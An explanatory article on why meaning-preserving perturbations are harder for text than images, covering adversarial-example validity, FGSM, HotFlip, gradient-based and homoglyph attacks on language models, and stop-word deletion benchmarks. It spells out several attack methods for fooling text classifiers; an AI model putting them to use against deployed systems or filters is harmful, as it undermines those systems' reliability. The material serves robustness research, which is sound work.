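# Changing text without changing its meaning: why it is harder than for images or code, and what synonym substitution contributes

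## What a perturbation is and why images tolerate small ones

In machine learning, a perturbation is a deliberate, usually small change to a model's input. To test how reliable a model is, researchers slightly alter an input that it handles correctly and check whether its answer changes. The model being tested is called the target model. If its answer changes when the correct answer has not, the altered input is an adversarial example. A procedure that searches for such inputs is an adversarial attack, even if no one intends harm. Early research was on spam filters and image classifiers, and later research extended to text and program code.

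The test works only if the correct answer stays the same, because a model isn't wrong to change its answer when the question has changed. With photographs, researchers can usually keep the correct answer the same by making the change too small to see. With programs, they can choose edits that don't affect what the program does. Sentences are harder because even a one-word change is visible and may alter the meaning.

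### What makes an adversarial example valid

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a negative film review: "Skip the film and buy the Philip Glass soundtrack CD." Changing "film" to "films" was enough to flip the answer of BERT, a language model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. A reader can still tell from the altered sentence that the reviewer disliked the film.

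Write f for the target model, x for the original input and x′ for the perturbed one, and let O(x) stand for the correct answer, which in practice means the answer that people give. A valid adversarial example meets three conditions:

1. f(x) = O(x): the model was right before the change.
2. f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model gives a different answer after it.
3. O(x′) = O(x): the correct answer has not moved.

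A program can check the first two by running the model twice and consulting the answer key. The third needs a person to look at each new input, and an attack may try thousands. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that the usual definition for images requires only that x′ lie close to x, on the unstated assumption that closeness ensures the third condition.

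An edit to a text can be held to two standards. A meaning-preserving edit keeps the meaning the same. A label-preserving edit keeps the correct answer to the task (the "label") the same, even if the meaning shifts a little. Changing "film" to "movie" in the review meets both standards. Changing "buy" to "borrow" alters the advice, but the review stays negative, so the edit is only label-preserving. Changing the review to "See the film and buy the Philip Glass soundtrack CD" meets neither standard, and a model that now answers "positive" is right.

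An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label too, but this depends on the task. If the program had to sort reviews by formality, "Skip the flick" and "Skip the film" might need different labels, even though they mean much the same thing. Morris and colleagues give the example of distinguishing Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

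Translation is at the other extreme because a translation has to carry nearly everything in the sentence. Even changing "film" to "films" calls for a different output. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore ask for attacks on translation systems to preserve the meaning of the source sentence. Without that requirement, they note, "he's very friendly" would pass as a valid perturbation of "he's very adversarial", and the attack would count as a success even though the translation should have changed.

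Some attacks change a text's meaning and preserve only the correct label. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. To the end of each paragraph they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the true one, fell from 75% to 36%. When people read paragraphs with one randomly chosen added sentence, their scores dropped by only 3.4 points, which is good evidence that the correct answers had not changed.

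### A limit on every pixel

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Each value is typically a whole-number brightness level from 0 to 255, which software rescales to the range from 0 to 1, so one step of brightness becomes 1/255.

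Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a wrong class of their choosing, and for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. After such changes, AlexNet labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich", though it had classified the originals correctly. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps. The researchers argued that imperceptible changes to an image do not normally change what it shows.

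The most common way to make "tiny" exact is to limit the change to each value separately. Choose a small number ε and require

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

The largest single change is called the max norm of the perturbation, and all the images that satisfy the limit make up the max-norm ball around x, which is geometrically a cube. A common ε is 8/255, or eight brightness steps. A computer can check the limit by subtraction, so no one has to judge whether a person would see the difference. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such limits as "a proxy for preserving visual similarity" and say that resisting changes within them is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be robust.

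A very small ε has a stronger justification than human eyesight. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observes that an 8-bit image discards every difference below 1/255. A classifier should therefore not change its answer when every value changes by less than the camera or file format can record. At 8/255 this argument no longer applies, and the limit depends on the claim that people will see the same thing.

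### How many small changes add up

Why should a change that nobody can see have any effect on a model? Goodfellow and colleagues answer with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If a high score means "panda", the score falls as far as the limit allows when every value moves by the full ε, down where its weight is positive and up where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute size of that value's weight. If there are n values and their weights have an average absolute size of m, the score falls by ε × m × n in total.

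For the photograph above, with ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.001, this comes to

8/255 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7.

Each value contributes very little, but the sum can change the model's answer. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic function, a shift of 4.7 can take it from 91% confidence in the right answer to 91% confidence in the wrong one. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, and with the same weights the shift would be about 0.025. The shift grows with the number of values, provided that the weights do not shrink as that number increases.

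The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the contributions nearly cancel. With weights all of size 0.001, the typical shift is about 0.012, almost four hundred times smaller than the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

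A deep network is not linear, so it has no single list of weights to read off. It does have a gradient, which indicates for each input value whether a slight increase would make the model's error larger or smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues built an attack on this, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the error measure that the developers used in training, θ stands for the model's internal parameters and y for the correct answer. The symbol ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the error with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each value. The whole attack costs one gradient computation. With ε = 0.007 it changed the classification of a photograph of a panda. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, it gave one kind of neural network an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. (An ε of 0.25 would be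 large for a photograph, but the digits are close to pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without trouble.)

Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts some doubt on this explanation. It reports that networks were markedly less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions, which contradicts the explanation's assumption. The attack works regardless, and in a linear model many small changes still add up to a large change in output.

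### Where the limit and the eye disagree

The max-norm ball is an imperfect measure of similarity even for images. It leaves out some pictures that look the same as the original. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting a photograph can produce a large numerical distance, though hardly anyone would notice the change. Leaving out such pictures narrows the test but does not invalidate it. A picture inside the ball that looks different is a worse problem, because the third condition then fails and the expected answer is wrong.

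Tramèr and colleagues looked for such pictures on MNIST. For each digit, they found the closest image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit. They then mixed the altered images with untouched digits and asked forty people to label them. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 21 of 100 altered images at ε = 0.3 and for 37 of 100 at ε = 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 88% of those within the 0.4 limit received a new label.

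One of the models they tested had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within 0.4 could move its answer away from the original label. The proof is correct, but the model's answers matched the human labels on only 63% of the 100 automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-made ones, because it kept giving the old answer for pictures that now showed something else. The usual measure counts these unchanged answers as robust.

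An ε of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps out of 255, far more than researchers allow on photographs, so the MNIST result does not apply directly to them. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that smaller changes can also affect what people see. A well-chosen change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small colour pictures in ten classes.

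A later, smaller study used the customary 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that withstood attack on 73.71% of 10,000 test images, a record at the time. They then examined the 2,629 images that had fooled it and judged 727 of them, about 7% of the test set, to be invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly matched its label. The figure is rough because the judges were three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4. The share of invalid images is probably lower for an ordinary classifier, because this model was unusually well defended, and earlier work cited in the paper found that attacks on defended models mislead people more easily.

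Researchers have often used the limit without checking any of this. Of 32 papers that *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed, 27 measured the size of a change by a pixel norm, and half of those did so because other papers had. There is still a reasonable case for using it. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Goodfellow and colleagues meant the limit as a toy problem that would be easy to score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that a model that fails on changes within the limit will almost certainly also fail under more realistic attacks. On the evidence so far, the limit works well enough at small ε that most images keep their labels, but it becomes less reliable as ε grows.

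A better measure of distance would still leave some of the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could correctly classify any new input by copying the label of its nearest known neighbour. Any practical limit on distance is therefore an approximation, for both text and images.

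### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

Language models also work with numbers, but they first split the text into units called tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or a piece of a word, and in code it is a name, a symbol or a keyword. The first layer of the network then looks up a list of numbers for each token, as Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) describe in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. For a word, this list is called its word embedding. Training tends to place the embeddings of words used in similar ways, such as "film" and "movie", close together.

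The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings u and v and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If "film" had the embedding (3, 4) and "movie" had (4, 3), their similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Other networks, called sentence encoders, turn a whole sentence into a single embedding, so the same formula can compare the review before and after an edit. Many attacks on text set a minimum cosine similarity in place of the maximum ε used in attacks on images.

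## Why text has no equivalent of a small pixel change

An attacker who changes every pixel value by a brightness step or two can be fairly sure that the picture still shows the same thing. Applying this method to text raises two separate difficulties. The attacker has to search an enormous number of possible edits for one that changes the model's answer, and also has to know that the edit is valid, meaning that the correct answer has stayed the same.

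Papers often conflate the problem of searching for an edit with the problem of judging whether it preserves meaning. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, list both among the differences between images and text, and they also treat edits that readers notice and edits that alter the meaning as one problem. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, separate the two more cleanly. They write that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that even with a measure, one could not easily minimise it by following a gradient, because text is discrete. Researchers have since made a lot of progress on search, but this has done little to ensure that edits preserve meaning.

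### A small step lands between words

A digital image is discrete too, since pixel values are whole numbers, but these values are so close together that an attacker can ignore the gaps. The attacker computes the ideal change and then rounds each value to the nearest whole number, which moves it by at most half a brightness step. Words are much further apart. A vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 points in a space of several hundred dimensions.

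Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, give the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, as "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly". The following two-dimensional embeddings are invented, but they keep those neighbours:

| Word | Embedding | Distance from "expensive" | Cosine similarity to "expensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
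| expensive | (4, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| pricey | (4.4, 3.6) | 0.72 | 0.999 |
| cheaper | (4, 2) | 1.00 | 0.984 |
| costly | (3, 4) | 1.41 | 0.960 |

Suppose the gradient shows that the model's error grows fastest when the second number falls. A step of 0.3 in that direction leads to (4, 2.7). No word is there, and the nearest is still "expensive", so rounding restores the original sentence. A step of 0.6 leads to (4, 2.4), which is 0.4 from "cheaper" and 0.6 from "expensive", so rounding produces "cheaper". The result changes from "expensive" to "cheaper" at a step of 0.5, and no step in this direction produces "pricey" or "costly". The attacker gets either the original sentence or one that means nearly the opposite.

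This example involves both difficulties. The empty space at (4, 2.7) complicates the search, and the closeness of "cheaper" creates a validity problem that would remain even if the attacker could jump straight to any word in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues criticise an early embedding-space attack on the same grounds. A small step could end at an unrelated word because nothing guarantees that neighbouring words have similar meanings.

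### Using gradients to rank swaps

An attacker could try every edit instead of using gradients. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000, that means about 600,000 single-word swaps, each needing one run of the model. With two swaps, the number rises to about 170 billion.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a much cheaper way. They used the gradient to rank the available swaps, so they never had to take a small step and round it. Their method represents each character as a "one-hot" vector, a list with one place for every character in the alphabet, which holds a 1 in the place of the character concerned and 0 everywhere else. Swapping character a for character b moves the 1 from a's place to b's. The gradient gives, for each place, the rate at which the model's error J would grow if the number there increased. The estimated effect of the swap is therefore

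gain(a → b) = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

If the gradient at some position is 0.2 for "d" and 0.9 for "P", changing "d" to "P" should raise the error by about 0.7. This is an estimate, because it assumes the error changes linearly over the jump from 0 to 1. But one forward and one backward run of the model are enough to rank every single-character swap in the text. The program makes a promising swap, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping several of the best versions.

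Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that processes news texts character by character and sorts them into four categories. In a sentence about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the model's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. When the attack could alter up to 10% of the characters, the classifier gave wrong answers with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. The network's internal representations show how one letter can matter so much, since after "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest word was "moral".

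Misspellings largely avoid the validity problem, because a reader who sees "mooP" recovers "mood". Ebrahimi and colleagues also allowed a character change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, which stops "not" from turning into "now". They had crowd workers classify 600 texts, half of them altered, and median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones. They concluded that their edits rarely change the meaning. The workers' answers directly show only that the edits preserved the labels, though the broader conclusion is also plausible for scattered typing errors. But misspellings are conspicuous, and Yang and colleagues point out that a spell checker placed in front of the classifier can easily detect and remove them.

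The same formula works for whole words, with the vocabulary in place of the alphabet, but it doesn't take meaning into account. In "this was a good movie", it may well rank "bad" as the best replacement for "good". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore added automatic filters, usually called constraints in papers, to reject unsuitable swaps. The two words had to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and be the same part of speech. The program also could not replace stop words (very common words such as "the") or swap a word for another form of itself.

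With these filters, the attack on a classifier of film reviews produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. This figure is not directly comparable with the 90% for characters because the models and tasks differ, but Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the low number to the strict filters. Even so, one published example replaces "exudes" with "infuses" in a remark that an actor "exudes none of the charm" that might keep an audience interested, although the two verbs have different meanings.

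*OutFlip* (2021), a later method that builds on HotFlip, maximises the estimated gain subject to two separate conditions, a minimum word similarity and a matching part of speech. The gradient helps only with the maximising, so someone still has to choose the conditions. Later attacks mostly do so by listing likely synonyms in advance.

### Gradient descent on text

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, made ordinary gradient descent possible for text. (Transformers are the type of network to which BERT belongs.) Their program does not commit itself to one token at each position. It keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and at the start most of the probability lies on the original token. The model then receives a weighted average of the embeddings. If "expensive" has a probability of 70% and "cheaper" 30%,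 the average in the example above is

0.7 × (4, 3) + 0.3 × (4, 2) = (4, 2.7),

the same empty point that was useless before. Now it stands for a set of odds, and the program can shift the odds a little at a time. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise and pushes the averages towards single tokens, so that they resemble real text. At the end the program draws actual texts from the probabilities, up to 100 of them, until the model misclassifies one.

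While it adjusts the odds, the program tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

attack loss + λ₁ × unnaturalness + λ₂ × (1 − similarity)

The attack loss reaches zero once the model scores a wrong answer above the correct one by a chosen margin. A language model measures unnaturalness, which is high when the text contains improbable sequences of words. BERTScore measures similarity by comparing the embeddings of tokens in their context. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much unnaturalness and similarity count.

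This worked very well as a search method. It lowered BERT's accuracy on a set of news texts from 95.1% to 2.5%, while BERT-Attack, an earlier word-replacement attack, had lowered it to 10.6%. Across three models and five datasets, accuracy after the attack was nearly always below 10%, and the attack took about 20 seconds per text. It requires access to the model's gradients, but texts that Guo and colleagues prepared using one model often caused errors in others too.

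Their evidence that the changes preserved the meaning is much weaker. They report the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, which was 0.82 for BERT on the news texts. They describe the changes as minimal, but some of their examples appear to change the meaning. In one task, the model decides whether a second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first statement was that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values "where available". The second was that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water, and the correct answer was "contradiction". The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the model answered that the second statement follows from the first. That answer is reasonable for the new sentence, so the example very likely fails the third condition for a valid adversarial example. In a news text, the attack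 changed accession talks between the European Union and Turkey into talks with Barcelona.

A larger λ₂ restrains such changes, but Guo and colleagues found that the attack then needs more attempts to reach the same success rate. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses the same search technique on pieces of words and limits changes in their appearance and length. These too are quantities a computer can calculate, used in place of a judgement about meaning that it cannot make reliably.

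### Why distance does not track meaning

The most obvious measure of change in a text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Counted in words, the distances from "The film is not worth watching" look like this:

| Altered sentence | Edit distance in words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The movie is not worth watching | 1 | same |
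| The film is worth watching | 1 | opposite |
| The film is now worth watching | 1 | opposite |
| Nobody should bother with this movie | 6 | nearly the same |

Limiting changes to one word allows edits that reverse a sentence's meaning but rules out a good paraphrase. Raising the limit to six words allows the paraphrase, but also every other six-word sentence in English. Counting characters doesn't help either, since "not" and "now" differ by a single letter. Guo and colleagues give inserting "not" as an example of a small edit that changes the meaning. They add that a suitable distance is hard to define for any discrete input, but that the problem is especially serious for text because language is so sensitive to small edits.

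An attacker who doubts that an altered image still has its original label can choose a smaller ε, the most that any pixel may change. An attacker can't always do the same with text, because the smallest possible change to the words may already reverse the sentence's meaning.

Embeddings improve on edit distance because they capture the relation between words like "film" and "movie". They are much less reliable at separating synonyms from opposites. In the table of embeddings above, any minimum similarity low enough to admit "costly" also admits "cheaper". *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) attributes this to how embeddings are trained. Many come from networks trained to predict words or sentences from their surroundings, and opposites appear in the same surroundings. "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" fit equally well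 into most reviews, so a sentence encoder may place them close together.

Herel and colleagues propose a measure that averages the embeddings from seven classifiers, each trained on human-labelled examples. If the labels distinguish good films from bad ones, the two sentences should be far apart. The measure improves by relying on classifiers, which can themselves be wrong. This fits the theoretical result of Tramèr and colleagues that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

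### Adding a sentence instead of changing one

In 2017 Jia and Liang concluded that the natural counterpart of an imperceptible change to an image would be a paraphrase. They decided against using paraphrases, arguing that reliable ones are hard to generate automatically because "most edits to a sentence do actually change its meaning". They did not measure how many do. The claim is plausible, but it matters less when an edit only has to preserve the label.

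The sentence that they added at the end of each paragraph instead did not have to mean the same as anything. It only had to avoid contradicting the correct answer, which is easier to arrange and easier for people to check. The procedure had four steps:

1. A program altered the question so that it asked about something else. It replaced nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with nearby words in embedding space. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
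2. It chose a false answer of the same grammatical or named type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About fifty hand-written rules combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each corrected the wording, and three others removed any version that was ungrammatical or conflicted with the correct answer.

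The attack then tried each surviving version on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. In a closer study of four of the sixteen models, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. A cruder variant added ten words of gibberish, chosen by repeated trial, and reduced the four models' average F1 score to 6.7%.

Jia and Liang checked validity with unusual care, going through 100 of the errors by hand. They found only one added sentence that could pass as an answer to the question, after "Muslim" had been changed to "Islamic". People's scores fell by 13.1 points on the full attack and by 3.4 points on a single randomly chosen sentence. Much of that difference comes from the scoring, which kept the worst result from up to five groups of readers and so also counted their ordinary slips. Only 27.3% of the readers' new errors came from the added sentence.

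The method is limited because it tests for a different fault than an adversarial image does. An adversarial image exposes oversensitivity, in which a model treats two versions of the same thing as different. The added sentence exposes what Jia and Liang call overstability, in which a model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. A model could pass this test and still fail on a paraphrase. The method also requires a task in which extra text doesn't change the answer. A sentence added to a film review might change the reviewer's verdict.

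Retraining on such sentences raised one model's score under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used other false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. All these scores come from systems built before BERT, so they don't show how well current models would do.

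### Characters that look the same

Readers can easily notice changes to a text's wording, but not every change to a text file. Herel and colleagues' assertion that in text "an indistinguishable modification simply cannot exist" therefore holds only for wording, as does Zhang and colleagues' description of small changes to text as easily perceptible. A computer stores each character as a numerical code defined by the Unicode standard, and some characters with different codes look alike, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) describes these characters, called homoglyphs, as similar in appearance but different in script and code, and notes that the resemblance depends on the font. Unicode also contains characters that take up no visible space.

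Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bad Characters* that changes of this kind can disrupt language systems while the text looks the same to a reader. Three such changes made most of the tested models practically useless, and the attacks also worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains the effect by how models split text into tokens. The substituted character is not in the model's vocabulary, so the word becomes an "unknown" token or the wrong word pieces, and the model receives different embeddings from the start.

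Some changes to text are invisible to the reader, such as replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic lookalike. These edits meet the validity condition about as well as faint pixel noise does, because the reader sees the same sentence. But they are much easier to detect. A slightly altered brightness value is as ordinary as the original, whereas any program that checks character codes can detect a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. The Unicode Consortium notes in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) that machines can easily distinguish two character sequences that people may confuse. Software can often restore the usual characters before the text reaches the model, so Boucher and colleagues recommend cleaning the input.

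Cleaning has limits. The Consortium publishes a list of look-alikes with about 6,565 entries, but according to the blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, it is meant for detecting suspicious text, not rewriting it. Some invisible characters also affect meaning. The Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "names" without a certain invisible character and "a letter" with it, because the character changes how the neighbouring letters join. A program that deleted all such characters would change the meaning of some text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that, even without cleaning, most popular language models recognise many look-alikes and restore the original character, although they miss others that people read easily.

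An attack with look-alike characters tests how a system turns character codes into tokens. It leaves the words unchanged, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle different wording. To test that, researchers have to change the words and show, for each kind of edit, why the correct answer should stay the same.

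## When stop words can be removed

The simplest way to change a text's wording is to delete words, usually stop words, which a program looks up in a fixed list called a stop list. Lists differ, but most contain "the", "and" and the common prepositions, and many contain "not". Attacks that use synonyms usually leave stop words unchanged. Other robustness tests delete them, on the assumption that they add too little to affect the correct answer.

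### Word counts and topics

Stop lists come from document retrieval, in which a program looks for the documents that best match a query. Early systems relied on counts of each word in a document and ignored word order. Very common words distort such counts because nearly every document contains them.

Take the titles "the history of the bridge" and "the price of the apple". Each contains "the" twice and three other words once. If the counts serve as the numbers in the cosine formula, the similarity of the two titles is

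(2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√7 × √7) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

Without "the" and "of", the titles have no words in common and their similarity is 0, which better reflects their topics. Deleting stop words also saves a lot of space. In the stories that *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) analysed, stop words made up about half of the words.

Removing stop words does little harm to a program that only counts words, because it has already discarded the word order. "From Boston to Denver" and "from Denver to Boston" produce identical counts, so the program cannot distinguish the two journeys whether or not it keeps "from" and "to". A language model processes the words in order and can distinguish them, but only if the prepositions are kept.

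### The relations that disappear

In each row of this table, two texts with different meanings become identical once a typical stop list has been applied:

| First text | Second text | Both after deletion | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film is worth watching | the film is not worth watching | film worth watching | negation |
| flights from Boston to Denver | flights to Boston from Denver | flights Boston Denver | direction |
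| all patients recovered | no patients recovered | patients recovered | quantity |
| more than 10 guests | no more than 10 guests | 10 guests | comparison |

Removing stop words damages "greater than 10" a little less, because "greater" is not on most stop word lists and a reader can probably understand "greater 10". *Charting trajectories of human thought* gives a less obvious example. Cinderella looks for a slipper hidden in the castle in one sentence, and looks at a slipper hidden by the castle in another. Both sentences become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle", and the researchers kept the stop words in their data.

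The table suggests a rule. Write s(x) for what remains of a text x after deletion and, as before, O(x) for the correct answer. If two texts leave the same remainder but have different correct answers, nobody can answer both correctly from the remainder alone. Deletion is therefore safe for a task only if

s(x₁) = s(x₂) implies O(x₁) = O(x₂)

for all the texts that the task may contain. A travel agency that sorts enquiries into flights, hotels and car hire meets this condition, because both requests about Boston and Denver belong under flights. An agency that books the tickets does not. In practice, deleting stop words is safe when the task does not depend on the relations that these words express. Long texts leave some room for error because they repeat themselves. A scathing film review will usually still read as negative after it has lost one "not". Even then the deletion is only label-preserving.

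Experiments with shortened prompts roughly fit the rule. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) scored each token by how much it contributed to the model's processing of the text and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. The dropped tokens include a lot of filler, though they are not the same as stop words. When one commercial model received only 80% of the tokens, its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.5% on classification and from 77.2% to 49.8% on reasoning problems.

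A closer test is *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), which removed articles and similar words, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and verbs such as "can" and "must" from questions. This removes "from", "than" and "no" but leaves "not", which grammarians class as an adverb. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and from 81.5% to 74.1% on yes-or-no questions. When only nouns, verbs and numbers remained, it scored 22.1% and 35.7%. The second score is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so many replies probably contained no usable yes or no.

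Some other results in *CAVEWOMAN* are hard to trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.4% on the unaltered GSM8K questions, but 95.1% on the same questions when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The low score probably comes from the prompt or from the way a program extracted the answers.

### What deletion costs on multiple-choice questions

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested stop-word deletion on a larger scale in *Brittlebench*, a study at Meta, which develops the Llama models. The October 2026 version covers two commercial models from 2025 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They applied many kinds of small edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks, which test academic knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. They call the edits "semantics-preserving", but define this as leaving the expected answer unchanged and keeping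 the information needed to find it, which makes the edits label-preserving.

The table shows the average percentage accuracy over the six benchmarks for prompts without worked examples. The last three columns show the loss in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | Original | Stop words deleted | Loss from deletion | Loss from extra spaces | Loss from paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
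| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 74.08 | 4.56 | 6.49 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 65.63 | 8.34 | 4.50 | 4.83 |
| Qwen-32b | 81.53 | 76.48 | 5.05 | 1.47 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-8b | 78.50 | 72.56 | 5.94 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-4b | 75.71 | 68.87 | 6.84 | 2.49 | 0.56 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 66.41 | 59.42 | 6.99 | 5.49 | 0.83 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 64.67 | 58.28 | 6.39 | 5.56 | −1.92 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 43.48 | 37.33 | 6.15 | 9.42 | −2.73 |

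Every model lost between 4.5 and 8.4 points when stop words were removed. All six open-weight models lost somewhat less when the prompt included worked examples. Qwen-32b's loss, for instance, fell from 5.05 to 3.63 points. Across all kinds of edit, a single small edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

For the lexical paraphrases in the last column, GPT-4o reworded each question by changing its vocabulary. Of the paraphrases that three annotators rated, about 98% received a 4 or 5 out of 5. Most models' scores hardly changed, but GPT-5 lost 4.83 points, though it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Romanou and colleagues caution that questions reworded by a language model may be easier for other language models to read.

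They also measured how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the edits. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Results vary between questions because some questions are harder than others, and within questions because the model gets some versions of a question right and others wrong. Suppose a model answers all four versions of one question correctly but only two of the four versions of another. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 within them. The "brittleness score" is the share within questions, here two thirds. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score is reliable only if the edits are harmless, because an error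 counts as brittleness even when the edit removed something that the reader needs.

### Brittle models or damaged questions

Deletion may cause losses because the models perform poorly on oddly worded questions, even when the shortened questions still contain everything a competent reader needs. It could also be that some of the questions have lost information and no longer have a clear answer.

Romanou and colleagues favour the first reading. To check it, they had GPT-5, this time with more reasoning, compare the original and edited questions and flag any edit that had changed or removed crucial information. It flagged five of 2,400 edits, which comprised 600 each of typing errors, stop-word deletions, merged words and split words. The failures described include deletions of "of" and "to" that made a relation between quantities ambiguous, and edits that broke up "greater than". The five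 failures involved two of the four kinds of edit, so at most four can have been stop-word deletions. That is under 0.7% of the 600, far too few to explain a loss of 4.56 points, let alone 8.34.

The results with extra spaces also support this reading. Adding runs of spaces removes no words, yet it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's performance more than the deletion did. If extra spaces can disrupt a model, missing articles may well do so too.

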